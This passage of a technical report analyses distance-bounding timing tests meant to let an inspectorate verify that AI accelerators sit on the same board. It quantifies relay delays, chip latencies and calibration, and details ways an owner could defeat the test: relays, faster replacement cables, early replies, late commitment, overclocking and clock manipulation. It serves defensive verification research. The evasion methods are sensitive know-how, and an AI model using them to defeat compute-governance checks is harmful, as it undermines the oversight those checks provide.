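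He also considers relays within a rack less harmful, because an attacker usually has about as much control over a neighbouring server as over the intended one. That reasoning makes sense for protecting an enclave's secrets. But if a rule specifies which accelerators must share a board, a relay to the next server could be enough to evade it, and even 1 microsecond of round-trip time corresponds to a distance of 150 metres.

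ProximiTEE also assumes that the attacker has no physical access to the computer or the USB device. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) calls it a strong assumption that a trusted device will remain intact in an untrusted environment. The inspectorate could not make that assumption about an owner who can physically modify the hardware.

### How much delay does a relay add?

A relay through ordinary computers is slow because the message passes through network cards and software at both ends. Dedicated circuits are thousands of times faster. Physicists need them for quantum position verification, which uses quantum signals to check where a device is. *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States* (2026) reports an additional delay of about 22 nanoseconds for a channel that sends bits through hollow-core fibre, in which light travels through air at nearly its vacuum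 speed. *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (2026) estimates that custom circuits could keep the combined transmission and measurement latency below 30 nanoseconds, even over many kilometres. That figure must exclude the light's travel time, which is more than 3 microseconds per kilometre. An attacker could build a relay from similar parts.

A simple digital repeater, which reads each bit and sends it on, might take only a few nanoseconds. Drimer and Murdoch mention a delay of 3 to 5 nanoseconds in the input and output circuits of their programmable chip. An analog relay saves some of this time by passing on the waveform without deciding whether it represents a 0 or a 1. *Analog Physical-Layer Relay Attacks with Application to Bluetooth and Phase-Based Ranging* (2022) applies this approach to Bluetooth distance measurement.

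At the other extreme, the owner could cut the connection on the board and solder in a cable. No device then has to receive or resend the message, so the only delay is the signal's travel time.

| What carries the message | Delay, apart from travel through the added distance | Distance light could cover, out and back, in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary computers and a short Ethernet cable | 153 microseconds | 23 km |
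| An InfiniBand link | 7 microseconds | 1 km |
| Fast optical equipment | 22 nanoseconds | 3.3 m |
| Input and output circuits of a programmable chip | 3 to 5 nanoseconds | 45 to 75 cm |
| Plain cable | None | None |

A timing test can reliably detect a relay only if the relay adds more delay than the test's slack. With less than a nanosecond of slack, a test would be precise enough to work at the scale of a circuit board, and the inspectorate could rule out everything in the table except the cable. An amplifier would also have to be extremely fast to escape detection.

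Rajaraman and colleagues deal with a similar problem in their 5G location system. They put the radio and the cryptographic circuits in the same package as the GPU, because any other arrangement leaves a "stretchable link" between them. A few extra metres of wire would make little difference in a system that looks for relays hundreds of kilometres long, but between two accelerators the inspectorate wants to limit the length of the wire itself, and the owner can reach both ends.

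### A faster wire in place of the board's own

Signals travel through the copper track on a circuit board, known as a trace, at only about half the speed of light. An owner can therefore replace the trace with a longer but faster path that takes the same time to cross.

Drimer and Murdoch measured the speed while testing a distance-bounding circuit of their own. A signal took 2.16 nanoseconds to travel along a 30-centimetre board trace, a speed of about 1.4 × 10⁸ metres per second. The journey there and back therefore takes 4.3 nanoseconds. At the speed of light, a signal could make a round trip in that time between two chips 65 centimetres apart:

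3.0 × 10⁸ m/s × 4.32 × 10⁻⁹ s / 2 ≈ 0.65 m

Even ordinary cable gives the owner some of this advantage. *A High-Performance, Reconfigurable, Fully Integrated Time-Domain Reflectometry Architecture Using Digital I/Os* (2021) describes how a chip can examine its own wiring by timing the echoes of a pulse. It gives typical signal speeds of 1.5 × 10⁸ metres per second for a board trace and 1.85 × 10⁸ for an HDMI cable.

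| Path between the chips | Signal speed | Separation that gives a 4.3-nanosecond round trip |
|---|---|---|
| The measured board trace | 1.4 × 10⁸ m/s | 30 cm |
| HDMI cable | 1.85 × 10⁸ m/s | 40 cm |
| Any path at the speed of light | 3.0 × 10⁸ m/s | 65 cm |

Hollow-core fibre carries signals at close to the speed in the last row, but converting the signal to light and back takes longer than the whole 4.3 nanoseconds. The owner would probably do better with an electrical cable that has mostly air around its conductor. The chips could also be farther apart in a straight line if the original trace wound across the board and the new cable ran straight.

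If signals cross the trace at the measured speed, a path at the speed of light can be a little over twice as long as the trace it replaces, so the gain is proportional to the trace's length. An owner could replace a 30-centimetre trace with a 65-centimetre path, but a 3-centimetre trace with a path of only about 6.5 centimetres. The extra distance might be enough to move an accelerator to a neighbouring board, or to take a guarantee processor out of the enclosure it is supposed to share with its accelerator, but it would not be enough to move either chip to another building.

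The inspectorate can allow for this by always calculating with the speed of light, but this makes the test stricter for honest owners. A 10-centimetre limit leaves two thirds of a nanosecond for the round trip. In that time, a signal moving between honest chips at 1.4 × 10⁸ metres per second can travel only 4.7 centimetres each way. Two honest chips joined by a 10-centimetre trace would therefore fail, even if they processed the bits instantly.

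A chip might also be able to detect the new cable directly, because part of an electrical pulse bounces back wherever the electrical properties of the wiring change. A badly made joint between trace and cable would produce an echo that was absent when the board left the factory. The owner could reduce the echo by choosing a cable whose electrical properties match those of the trace.

Drimer and Murdoch suggest another precaution, which is to limit the strength of the output signal. The payment terminals they tested could drive a signal through a two-metre cable, although a card should never be more than a few centimetres away. A chip with a weaker output would make a long cable harder to use, because the signal would degrade on the way. The owner could restore it with an amplifier, but that would add delay.

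These limits assume that the test has no slack. If L is the length of the honest trace, v the signal's speed along it and s the slack, the greatest separation that could pass is

d = L × c / v + c × s / 2

For the 30-centimetre trace, one nanosecond of slack raises the limit from 65 to 80 centimetres. Ten nanoseconds raise it to about 2.1 metres, a far larger increase than the owner can get from a faster wire alone.

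## How much distance hides in a chip's own delays?

At the speed Drimer and Murdoch measured, a signal takes about 1.4 nanoseconds to travel along 10 centimetres of circuit-board trace and back. Two current accelerators take more than a thousand times as long to exchange a short message. Almost all of that time is spent on processing inside the chips and in any switch between them, so a proximity test has to pick out a tiny travel time from a much larger processing delay.

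### Where the time goes

One round of the timed phase has six steps:

1. The measuring chip starts its timer, and its sending circuit turns the challenge bit into a voltage on the wire.
2. The signal crosses the wire.
3. The answering chip's receiving circuit decides whether the voltage means 0 or 1.
4. The answering chip's logic looks up the reply.
5. The reply goes back through the answering chip's sending circuit, the wire and the measuring chip's receiving circuit.
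6. The measuring chip's timer records the arrival at its next tick.

Links that carry ordinary data take longer. If a link uses error correction, the receiver usually has to wait for a whole block of bits before it can check any of them. A switch has to receive each message, choose an output and send the message on, once in each direction.

For a wire of length L that carries signals at speed v, the round-trip time is

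T = 2L/v + p

where p covers everything except travel along the wire. The remote verifier has to set a limit, T_max, that an honest pair of chips can meet. Call T_min the shortest round trip that anyone could get out of the hardware at the declared distance. Slack, s, is the difference between the two, and an attacker can turn it into distance:

s = T_max − T_min

extra distance ≤ c × s / 2

This comes on top of whatever the owner gains from a faster wire.

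The hard part is knowing T_min. Suppose honest chips spend 100 nanoseconds processing each bit. If the verifier can be sure that no owner could make the chips faster, those 100 nanoseconds belong in T_min and create no slack. If it can't, the safe choice is to count all 100 as slack, which would allow an extra 15 metres between the chips.

The timer also adds slack. If it ticks every 5 nanoseconds, it records the same time for a reply that arrives just after one tick and a reply that arrives just before the next. The time limit can then be up to 5 nanoseconds too long, which allows up to 75 centimetres of extra distance.

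### A working test over a wire

*Keep your enemies close* describes what appears to be the closest published precedent, a circuit that Drimer and Murdoch built to defend against their own card relay. It ran 64 rounds of Hancke and Kuhn's protocol over a wire. A single field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a type of reconfigurable chip, contained both the terminal's circuit and the card's. The signals left the chip, travelled along a cable or board trace and returned through another pin. Drimer and Murdoch tried lengths of 30 centimetres, 1 metre and 2 metres.

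Two lines of equal length connected the circuits, one for data and one for a clock signal. In each round, the terminal put the challenge on the data line and sent a clock edge down the clock line 5 nanoseconds later. When the edge arrived, the card read the challenge, selected a bit from one of its two tables, paused briefly and sent the bit back. The pause gave the selecting circuit time to finish switching. Otherwise, the circuit could have output a bit from the wrong table, and an attacker might have learned both possible replies.

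The pause could be as short as half a nanosecond, but Drimer and Murdoch used 8 nanoseconds in the trial for which they published a trace, which used the 30-centimetre line. The time in that trial, counted from when the terminal sent the clock edge, was divided roughly as follows.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Clock edge travels to the card | 2.16 ns |
| Card pauses before replying | 8 ns |
| Reply travels back | 2.16 ns |
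| Signal passes through the FPGA's input and output circuits | 3 to 5 ns |
| Total | 15.3 to 17.3 ns |

The terminal's clock ran at 200 megahertz, so it could read the reply only at multiples of 5 nanoseconds. It got the wrong bit when it read the line after 15 nanoseconds and the right one after 20. The total in the table falls between these two times, so 3 to 5 of the 20 nanoseconds came only from the timer's coarse resolution.

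Drimer and Murdoch give the resolution as 1.5 metres, the distance light travels in one tick. The signal covers the gap between the devices twice on a round trip, so one tick corresponds to 75 centimetres of separation.

They also estimate that an ideal attacker, who wastes no time and sends signals at the speed of light, would have to be within about 6 metres. This figure probably includes the signal's path as well, because their settings left 25 nanoseconds between the start of the challenge and the reading of the reply, enough for light to go out and back over only 3.75 metres.

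A version for accelerators could be much tighter. With the half-nanosecond pause and no delay in the input and output circuits, the 30-centimetre exchange would have taken 4.8 nanoseconds. Drimer and Murdoch suggest reading the line on both edges of each clock tick, which would halve the timer's step. For very short distances, they suggest replacing clock ticks with delay lines, which hold a signal back for a known time. The whole design used well under 0.5% of their FPGA, so chip area should not be the main obstacle.

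The experiment is weaker evidence of how two separate chips would behave, because both circuits were on one FPGA and it did not have to allow for manufacturing differences between the two sides. Drimer and Murdoch also assumed that the attacker could not interfere with the inside of the terminal, whereas an owner of accelerators has the measuring chip in its own building.

### How long accelerators take to answer

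A B200 running at 1.97 gigahertz completes a clock cycle in about half a nanosecond, which corresponds to 7.6 centimetres of distance. Its cycle counter is therefore almost fine enough for a test on a circuit board, but everything else involved takes many cycles.

Alpay and Alpay timed memory reads from each of the B200's 148 processing cores. A read from the core's own die took 278 cycles, and a read from the other die in the package took 308, a difference of 15.5 nanoseconds. Even the faster read took about 141 nanoseconds, long enough for light to travel 21 metres and back.

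The H100 has a single die, and its delays vary more. *DGNA* (Liu, Chen and Carlson, 2026) studied its L2 cache, a fast memory that all of the chip's cores share. A core took 295 cycles to read from the nearer half of the cache and 470 to read from the farther half, a gap of 175 cycles. Each half is also divided into two parts, which adds a smaller gap of 32 cycles.

In *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on the H800, a close relative of the H100, with latencies from 264.5 to 502 cycles. They list the H800's top clock speed as 1.755 gigahertz. At that speed, the H100's 175-cycle gap lasts about 100 nanoseconds, which corresponds to 15 metres in a distance test.

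A chip's delay also depends on what the chip has been doing. Liu and colleagues found that a core can read data faster if another core has already brought a copy into the nearer half of the cache. On the older A100, changing only the instruction that reads the data raised many of the read times from around 200 cycles to around 350. A test that runs as ordinary software would have to control all of this before it could estimate the length of the wire.

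Messages between GPUs take longer still. Nvidia's GPUs communicate over NVLink, the company's own high-speed connection, usually through a switch chip called NVSwitch. In *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode*, Thürmer, Scotto di Perto and colleagues (2026) timed round trips between two B300 GPUs. One GPU wrote a value into the other's memory, and a program on the second GPU detected it and wrote back. The fastest round trip took 1,610 nanoseconds. A read from a GPU's own L2 cache took 140 nanoseconds, so work in the caches accounted for less than 10% of the total.

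Thürmer and colleagues call their breakdown of the rest of the delay educated guesses. They assume that each pass through the switch takes 300 nanoseconds, a figure from the specification of UALink, a competing standard. A round trip passes through the switch twice, so the switch would account for about 600 nanoseconds. They assign more of the remaining delay to receiving than to sending, because the receiver has to decode the error correction.

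On two GB200s, Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026), in *Every μs Matters*, measured the parts in a different way. They estimated the time for a core to reach its L2 cache and return at 0.306 microseconds, and the time for a write to reach the other GPU at 0.792. A ping-pong contains two of each:

2 × 0.306 + 2 × 0.792 ≈ 2.2 microseconds

When Shen and colleagues say their best software approaches the "speed of light", they mean the fastest that the existing hardware allows. Light itself travels 237 metres in 0.792 microseconds.

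| What the measurement covers | Time | Distance light could cover, out and back |
|---|---|---|
| One clock cycle on a B200 | 0.5 ns | 7.6 cm |
| Extra time to cross between a B200's two dies | 15.5 ns | 2.3 m |
| Gap between near and far cache on an H100 | about 100 ns | 15 m |
| Reading a B300's own L2 cache | 140 ns | 21 m |
| Message between two B300s and back | 1,610 ns | 240 m |
| Message between two GB200s and back | about 2,200 ns | 330 m |

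Standard communication software gives similar results. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026), which examines Nvidia's library for sharing memory between GPUs, reports that 512-byte reads and writes between B200s in one server take 2.0 to 4.2 microseconds.

The same operations took 16 to 20 microseconds between servers over the InfiniBand network. According to *Completion-Path Credits* (2026), the UALink specification describes response times below one microsecond over short links, which would still allow the chips to be up to 150 metres apart.

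A quick reply over NVLink therefore doesn't prove that two chips are on the same board, or even in the same rack. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Scale-Up Networking* that fast accelerator networks like NVLink may extend across several servers or racks. NVIDIA says its H100-generation switches can connect up to 256 GPUs over copper or optical cables.

### What calibration can remove

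A long delay is not a problem in itself. If a chip always took exactly 1,000 nanoseconds to reply, the manufacturer could measure that delay once and sign the figure, and the verifier could subtract it. The manufacturer would have to measure each chip or count the variation between chips as slack.

A short delay is better than a long one, even when both are nominally fixed. Temperature, supply voltage and age all change the speed of a circuit, and the resulting error grows with the length of the delay. An error of 1% in a delay of 1,610 nanoseconds is 16 nanoseconds, or 2.4 metres, while the same percentage error in a one-nanosecond delay is 1.5 millimetres.

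A timer that counts clock cycles has a related problem, because GPUs change their clock speed as they work. *Methodology for GPU Frequency Switching Latency Measurement* (2025) reports that a change takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. A test lasting a few milliseconds may finish before the speed has settled, and a longer one may count cycles of different lengths. A timer with its own fixed-frequency clock would avoid this if the owner could not alter that clock.

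Calibration cannot remove variation between replies. Liu and colleagues list several causes in GPU memory, including the periodic refreshing of memory cells, failed address lookups, and changes in temperature and power state. The variation can be large. In *Quantum Data Processing Unit for Neutral-Atom Quantum Computers* (2026), a small Nvidia computer returned messages over Ethernet. When its GPU handled them, the median time was 6.40 microseconds, but the slowest 1% took at least 245 microseconds. When its CPU handled them, the median was 2.74 microseconds and the slowest 1% took at least 3.03 microseconds.

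### What averaging can and cannot do

The usual remedy for random variation is to repeat the measurement. If single replies vary with a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent replies has a standard deviation of σ/√n. With a σ of 20 nanoseconds and 10,000 replies, that is 0.2 nanoseconds, or 3 centimetres.

Alpay and Alpay found that average read times on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, typically varied by 0.09 cycles over six hours at full load, or about 5 millimetres at the card's listed clock speed. But each read took around 350 cycles, or 21 metres by the same conversion. Averaging made the measurement very repeatable, but it didn't show how much of those 21 metres a faster circuit could eliminate.

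Averages are also easy for an owner to manipulate. Suppose that, during calibration, nine replies in ten take 1,000 nanoseconds and the tenth takes 1,100 because the memory is busy, so the average is 1,010. The owner can stop all other work on the chips so that every reply takes 1,000 nanoseconds, then move the chips 1.5 metres farther apart, which adds 10 nanoseconds to each reply and brings the average back to 1,010.

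An attacker can also offset many late replies with one lucky guess. Take a test of 100 rounds in which the average must not exceed 1,000 nanoseconds, and honest replies take exactly that long. The attacker relays 99 replies, each 5 nanoseconds late. In the remaining round, he guesses the reply and delivers it after 505 nanoseconds:

(99 × 1,005 + 505) / 100 = 1,000

The attacker has gained 75 centimetres, and his guess is right half the time. If the limit applied to each round separately, he would have to guess in all 100 rounds.

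The measuring chip should therefore judge each reply by its individual time. It can still use repetition to cope with noise, because random delays such as memory refreshes can only add to the hardware's minimum reply time. It could set the limit so low that only the fastest 1% of honest replies meet it, and run enough rounds to collect 155 that do. About 20,000 rounds would almost always be enough, and at 1,610 nanoseconds each they would take 32 milliseconds.

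Every late reply would still have to be correct. Otherwise an attacker could question the answering chip early, reply promptly whenever the real challenge matched his guess, and let the other rounds count as late. If one wrong bit means failure, he has to get 155 prompt replies right with a 3/4 chance each, so his chance of success falls back to about 2⁻⁶⁴. For the same reason, a statistical filter that discards slow replies, like the one Liu and colleagues used to clean up their data, is safe here only if the measuring chip also checks the discarded replies.

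This method removes much of the slack caused by random delay, but it doesn't correct an error in the calibrated minimum or stop an owner from deliberately shortening that minimum.

### Three places to run the test

The timing test is easiest to run in software. A program on one GPU would write a challenge into the other's memory and time the reply, with no change to either chip. If the verifier subtracts nothing for the chips' own delays, a round trip of 1,610 nanoseconds between two B300s only shows that they are within about 240 metres of each other.

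Subtracting the switch's share would be risky, because the switch is a separate part that the owner might be able to bypass. Under Thürmer and colleagues' assumption, connecting the GPUs directly would save 600 nanoseconds, or 90 metres, and a round trip between two B300s would take about 1,010 nanoseconds. Some boards already have direct connections. *Move the Query, Not the Cache* (2026) describes one with four H100s linked to each other without a switch.

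If calibration accounted for all but 20 nanoseconds of this delay, the remainder would allow 3 metres of extra distance. A timing proof could still tell neighbouring racks from distant ones, but it could not show that two chips share a board. Twenty nanoseconds is slightly more than the B200's delay between dies or the smaller gap in the H100's cache, either of which could remain after calibration if the software could not choose exactly where in memory the reply came from.

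Security features make the software version harder. The B200 has a confidential-computing mode, which encrypts its data and lets an outsider check an attestation from the GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that submitting a single task to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds in this mode and 3.45 without it, so a test would have to run many rounds within one task. The mode also restricts fine-grained timers that would be useful for a software test, because an attacker could use them to infer secrets from how long operations take.

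The second option is the link controller, the circuit that puts data into packets and sends them over the connection. Timing there would exclude delays from the caches and the software, but would still include the time taken to send packets. Shen and colleagues treat a 128-byte block as the smallest unit that the memory system moves. An H100 link has two pairs of wires in each direction, and each pair carries 100 gigabits per second, so the block takes 5.1 nanoseconds to transmit. Sending one block each way takes 10.2 nanoseconds, excluding any processing, and light could travel 1.5 metres and back in that time.

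PCI Express, the standard connection between processors and add-in cards, has an optional feature that works at this level, called Precision Time Measurement. Its purpose is to synchronise clocks. One device records when its request leaves (t₁) and when the response arrives (t₄), and the other records when the request arrives (t₂) and when the response leaves (t₃). The one-way delay is

[(t₄ − t₁) − (t₃ − t₂)] / 2

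The subtraction removes the second device's processing time, however long it was. The messages give times in whole nanoseconds, so rounding at the two ends could cause up to 2 nanoseconds of error, or 30 centimetres of distance. Real devices may have coarser clocks.

This would not be a distance-bounding protocol as it stands, because the response doesn't depend on a secret and a device in the middle could supply it. It also relies on the second device to report t₂ and t₃ truthfully. A version with signed times and replies that depend on a secret might work well against a relay attack on two honest chips. There appears to be no public description of a similar feature in NVLink.

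Without such reports, we assume that the two controllers together take 100 nanoseconds per round trip. A signal may wait up to one tick each time it passes between circuits with separate clocks. With one-nanosecond ticks, four such crossings and the timer's step would leave up to 5 nanoseconds that calibration could not remove, equivalent to 75 centimetres of distance.

The third option is the signalling circuit, where a few gates would connect the receiving pin to the table of replies and the sending pin. We assume half a nanosecond for the lookup, as in the fastest setting of Drimer and Murdoch's circuit, and about another half nanosecond for all the input and output circuits together. The input and output circuits on their FPGA took several times longer, but they expected a purpose-built chip to allow tighter timing. We also assume that calibration and a good delay line leave only 0.1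 nanoseconds unexplained.

| Where the test runs | Processing delay | Extra distance if all of it is slack | Delay left after calibration | Extra distance after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, over a direct link | 1,010 ns | 150 m | 20 ns | 3 m |
| Link controller | 100 ns | 15 m | 5 ns | 75 cm |
| Signalling circuit | 1 ns | 15 cm | 0.1 ns | 1.5 cm |

A tenth of a nanosecond is demanding but plausible. NVIDIA says its H100-generation links send 50 billion symbols per second, so each symbol lasts a fiftieth of a nanosecond. However, those links send a continuous stream, and their receivers may take much longer than the length of one symbol to decode it. A single timed bit would probably be better sent over a separate, simpler wire.

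At this scale, the speed of signals in the trace matters as much as the chips. An attacker who replaces a 5-centimetre trace with a path that carries signals at the speed of light can place the chips almost 11 centimetres apart. The 0.1 nanoseconds of slack raise this to about 12 centimetres, so even the best version of the test could not enforce a 10-centimetre limit. It could with a 3-centimetre trace, where the maximum separation is about 8 centimetres.

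A connection this short would suit a small guarantee processor mounted beside its accelerator better than it would suit two large accelerators, because the wire has to cross part of each chip's package as well as the gap between them. The package of the H100-generation switch chip is 5 centimetres wide.

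## How can a reply be made to arrive too early?

An attacker can shorten the delays that designers build into a link. In the 2000s, researchers at Cambridge found several ways to do this on radio links without breaking any cryptography. An attacker can begin a reply before the challenge has ended, or make the answering device run faster than normal. He can also slow the clock that times the reply.

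### Starting before the challenge has ended

Some designers tried to shorten the timed phase by sending all the challenge bits in one message and timing a single exchange. Clulow, Hancke and colleagues (2006), in *So Near and Yet So Far*, showed that this is unsafe. They attacked, among others, a version of Brands and Chaum's protocol in which the timer stops when the first reply bit arrives. The answering device sends its replies in reverse order, so the first reply bit depends on the last challenge bit, which was meant to prevent the device from starting its reply early.

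A dishonest answering device can start replying two bit periods early by guessing the first reply bit. The second reply bit depends on the second-last challenge bit, which arrives one bit period before the last one, so the device can still get every bit after the guess right. The guess succeeds half the time, however long the message is. Each extra bit guessed gains two more bit periods but lowers the chance of success.

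The gain depends on how long a bit lasts. On a wire that carries 200 million bits per second, each bit lasts 5 nanoseconds, so one correct guess gains 10 nanoseconds, or 1.5 metres. On one pair of wires in an H100 link, at 100 gigabits per second, a correct guess gains only 3 millimetres.

A dishonest device can save more time when the challenge and reply are sent as packets. An honest device waits for the checksum at the end of the challenge packet, then sends a header before its reply. A dishonest one can ignore the checksum and send the predictable header while it is still working out the answer. If the header is 16 bytes long and the checksum 4, this saves 1.6 nanoseconds at 100 gigabits per second, which makes the device appear 24 centimetres closer. Error correction could let it save far more. If honest receivers wait for a 50-nanosecond block before decoding it, a device that reads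 the raw bits as they arrive could save nearly all of that time and appear up to 7.5 metres closer. Clulow and colleagues note that the attacker may have to replace a standard communications chip with a specially programmed one.

Drimer and Murdoch describe a similar weakness in card payments, which a relay attacker could use even with an honest card. The card gives the terminal a list that sets the order in which to send its data. If the card doesn't sign that list, an attacker can reorder it so that the terminal sends its random challenge near the start of a 30-byte message instead of at the end. The attacker forwards the challenge at once and fills in the rest of the message, which is predictable. The real card can then reply before the terminal has finished sending the message. At the card's top clock speed, this gains about 27 milliseconds, enough for light to travel 4,000 kilometres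 and back.

Single-bit rounds remove these weaknesses, because there is no header to send early and no later bit to wait for. But they require a separate channel for the timed bits, which Clulow and colleagues also recommend.

### Reading a bit early and sending it late

A bit takes time to send, and a radio receiver often adds up the signal over that whole period before deciding between 0 and 1, so that noise averages out. An attacker with a cleaner signal, perhaps from standing closer or using a better antenna, can decide sooner, which is called early detection. If the attacker's signal-to-noise ratio is m times what an ordinary receiver needs, he can decide after about 1/m of the bit period.

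Late commitment works at the sending end. The attacker sends nothing for most of the bit period, then transmits at m times the normal amplitude during the last 1/m of it. The receiver gets the same total signal over the bit period, but the attacker can wait until almost the end to choose the bit's value.

A relay can use both. Suppose m is 5. The attacker's device beside the measuring chip knows the challenge after a fifth of the bit period. A second device, beside the distant answering chip, has already started an empty bit and doesn't have to choose its value until the last fifth. That leaves three fifths of a bit period for the signal to travel between them, and the reply gains as much on the way back. If B is the length of a bit, the extra distance is

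d ≤ c × B × (1 − 2/m)

With ideal equipment, m is very large and the limit approaches the distance that light travels in one bit period.

| Channel | Length of one bit or symbol | Upper limit on the distance gained |
|---|---|---|
| Small radio sensor (38.4 kilobits per second) | 26 microseconds | 7.8 km |
| Contactless card (106 kilobits per second) | 9.4 microseconds | 2.8 km |
| Wire at 200 megabits per second | 5 nanoseconds | 1.5 m |
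| Wire with half-nanosecond pulses | 0.5 nanoseconds | 15 cm |
| H100 link (50 billion symbols per second) | 0.02 nanoseconds | 6 mm |

Hancke and Kuhn demonstrated late commitment on two commercial receivers, one of a type used in sensor networks and the other made for contactless-card readers. According to Hancke, the sensor receiver had a filter that removed glitches much shorter than a bit. He started some bits with the wrong value and corrected them 22 microseconds later. The filter discarded each false start as a glitch, so the output looked as if the bits had been right from the start. In a distance test, gaining 22 microseconds would make a device seem 3.3 kilometres closer than it is.

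Against the card reader's receiver, which added up the signal over each bit, the attacker gained about 2.5 microseconds, or 375 metres. Hancke gives twice this distance because he counts how far light travels in one direction. A limiter in the amplifier prevented a very strong burst at the end of the bit, so the attacker had to commit to a value sooner.

Wired receivers have similar tolerances. Drimer and Murdoch note that payment cards and terminals are designed to read each bit at its midpoint. An attacker who reads at the start of the bit and sends just before the midpoint gains half a bit period in each direction.

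The simplest defence is to make the bits shorter. If that isn't possible, Hancke suggests that the receiver read each bit once, as early as possible, and only during the timed phase. He also suggests separate thresholds for 0 and 1, so that a signal between them counts as neither. Both methods cause more errors even without an attack, because the receiver uses less of the signal's energy or rejects more borderline signals. The test therefore needs more rounds.

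The measuring chip could also time the exchange more strictly, by starting its timer when the challenge bit first appears on the wire and stopping it at the last moment when the reply could still change. An attacker would then gain nothing by detecting the challenge bit early or committing to the reply late, because the measured time would already include both bit periods. With half-nanosecond pulses, this would make honest chips look up to 15 centimetres farther apart.

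### Speeding up the answering chip

A contactless card takes its clock from the reader's 13.56-megahertz radio signal. When Hancke raised that frequency by 2 megahertz, the card's reply began about 10 microseconds early, enough to make the card appear 1.5 kilometres closer. The reply ended about 30 microseconds early because the faster clock also shortened every bit. The relevant standard allows the frequency to deviate by only 7 kilohertz, and one earlier timing scheme had relied on that limit, but the card kept working at almost 300 times that deviation.

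Some receivers recover their clock from the incoming data instead. If the data arrives slightly too fast, the receiver's clock speeds up to match, within the range its circuits can follow.

A faster clock saves more time when the answering chip has more work to do. Drimer and Murdoch give the example of a card that takes 100 milliseconds to perform an encryption. Running it 1% faster saves about a millisecond, which could hide 150 kilometres of distance. If an accelerator took 1,000 nanoseconds to prepare a reply and tolerated a clock running 5% too fast, its owner could save about 48 nanoseconds, enough to hide about 7 metres.

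Hancke proposes building the reply circuit from logic that reacts as soon as its input changes, without waiting for a clock. Changing the clock then has no effect, but the circuit's speed still depends on its temperature and supply voltage. Drimer and Murdoch warn that an attacker might shorten a card's delay line by cooling the card. If cooling took 10% off the 8-nanosecond pause in their trial, the attacker would gain 12 centimetres. Hancke thought such interference would be difficult for someone secretly reading a card in a victim's pocket. It would be much easier for an owner with the board on a bench.

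A temperature-compensated delay line would help, but it would cost more. Drimer and Murdoch suggest a cheaper option: make the delay very short, perhaps under a nanosecond, and have the terminal count it as zero. An attacker then gains nothing by speeding up the card, because even an instant reply would have to come from within the distance limit.

The disadvantage is that an honest chip's processing delay then counts as distance. Even with the signalling circuit and a 5-centimetre trace, an honest round trip would take about 1.7 nanoseconds, so the inspectorate would have to accept a limit of about 26 centimetres.

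### Slowing the clock that times the reply

Counting the processing delay as zero does not protect the measuring chip's own clock. If that clock runs slow by a fraction ε, a round trip that really takes T appears to take (1 − ε)T. The hidden time is εT, which allows an extra distance of

c × ε × T / 2

The table shows what a clock running 1% slow would hide.

| True round-trip time | Time hidden | Extra distance |
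|---|---|---|
| 1.7 nanoseconds (signalling circuit, 5-centimetre trace) | 0.017 nanoseconds | 3 mm |
| 20 nanoseconds | 0.2 nanoseconds | 3 cm |
| 1 microsecond | 10 nanoseconds | 1.5 m |
| 186 microseconds (ProximiTEE's time limit) | 1.9 microseconds | 280 m |

Calibration doesn't remove this error. Suppose the verifier knows that processing takes 980 nanoseconds of a one-microsecond round trip. Subtracting that leaves 20 nanoseconds for travel, but the slow clock still fails to count 10 nanoseconds, which is half the remaining time. This is another reason to keep the processing delay short.

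Slowing the clock matters less if both chips share it. A 1% slowdown also slows the answering chip's logic by 1%, so processing takes the same number of ticks and only the travel time appears shorter. For a 10-centimetre trace, that gains the owner about 2 millimetres. But an owner who can rewire the board could give the measuring chip a clock 1% too slow and the answering chip one 1% too fast. For 1,000 nanoseconds of clocked processing, this would hide about 20 nanoseconds, or 3 metres.

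### The clock attacks on ultra-wideband

Phones and car keys use ultra-wideband radio to measure short distances with pulses about 2 nanoseconds long. According to *Resilient Random Time-hopping Reply against Distance Attacks in UWB Ranging* (2024), an earlier version of the main standard, 802.15.4a, was vulnerable to early detection and late commitment because each message began with a predictable structure. The IEEE, the engineering institute that sets the standard, repaired this in the successor, 802.15.4z, by adding an encrypted sequence of pulses that an attacker can't predict.

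Anliker, Camurati and Čapkun (2023), in *Time for Change*, attacked the clocks instead. In single-sided ranging, one device sends a message, and the other waits a known time before it replies. The first device subtracts the wait from the round-trip time. The wait may last several milliseconds, so a tiny difference between the two clocks would ruin the result. The first device corrects for this difference by estimating it from the reply's radio frequency, which depends on the same crystal as the other device's clock.

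In the attack they call Mix-Down, the attacker passes on the reply at a slightly lower frequency. The first device infers that the other's clock is slow, so the wait must have lasted longer than planned. It subtracts too much and gets a distance that is too short. With a reply time of 2 milliseconds and a false clock difference of 40 parts in a million, the error is

c × 0.002 s × 0.00004 / 2 = 12 m

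The attacker doesn't change the pulses' content, so encrypting them doesn't prevent the attack. Anliker and colleagues tried it on two commercial chips 10 metres apart, with a reply time of 5 milliseconds, and reduced the measured distance to zero. They used about $400 of components plus software-controlled radios costing around $1,000. The attack also worked from 5 metres with the answering device in another room, where the attacker had no access to it.

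Anliker and colleagues point out that this correction would have defeated simple overclocking. If the answering device's clock ran fast, the first device would detect the higher frequency and adjust for it. The same adjustment makes Mix-Down possible.

Double-sided ranging prevents Mix-Down because each device times the other, and combining the two measurements largely cancels the difference between the clocks. The extra messages take more time and power. The Apple and Samsung devices that Anliker and colleagues examined all used the double-sided method by default.

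A planned version of the standard, 802.15.4ab, creates another problem because it spreads each message over several milliseconds to make weak signals easier to detect. Anliker and colleagues describe an attack called Stretch-and-Advance, in which the attacker sends his own copy of the message's predictable opening, a little early and slightly slowed down. By the time his copy reaches the unpredictable part, those bits are arriving from the real sender and he can pass them on. The copy looks to the receiver like an early message from a device with a slow clock. Anliker and colleagues calculated that the attack could shorten a measured distance by more than 90 metres, even in double-sided ranging, but they could not test it because no hardware for the new version existed yet.

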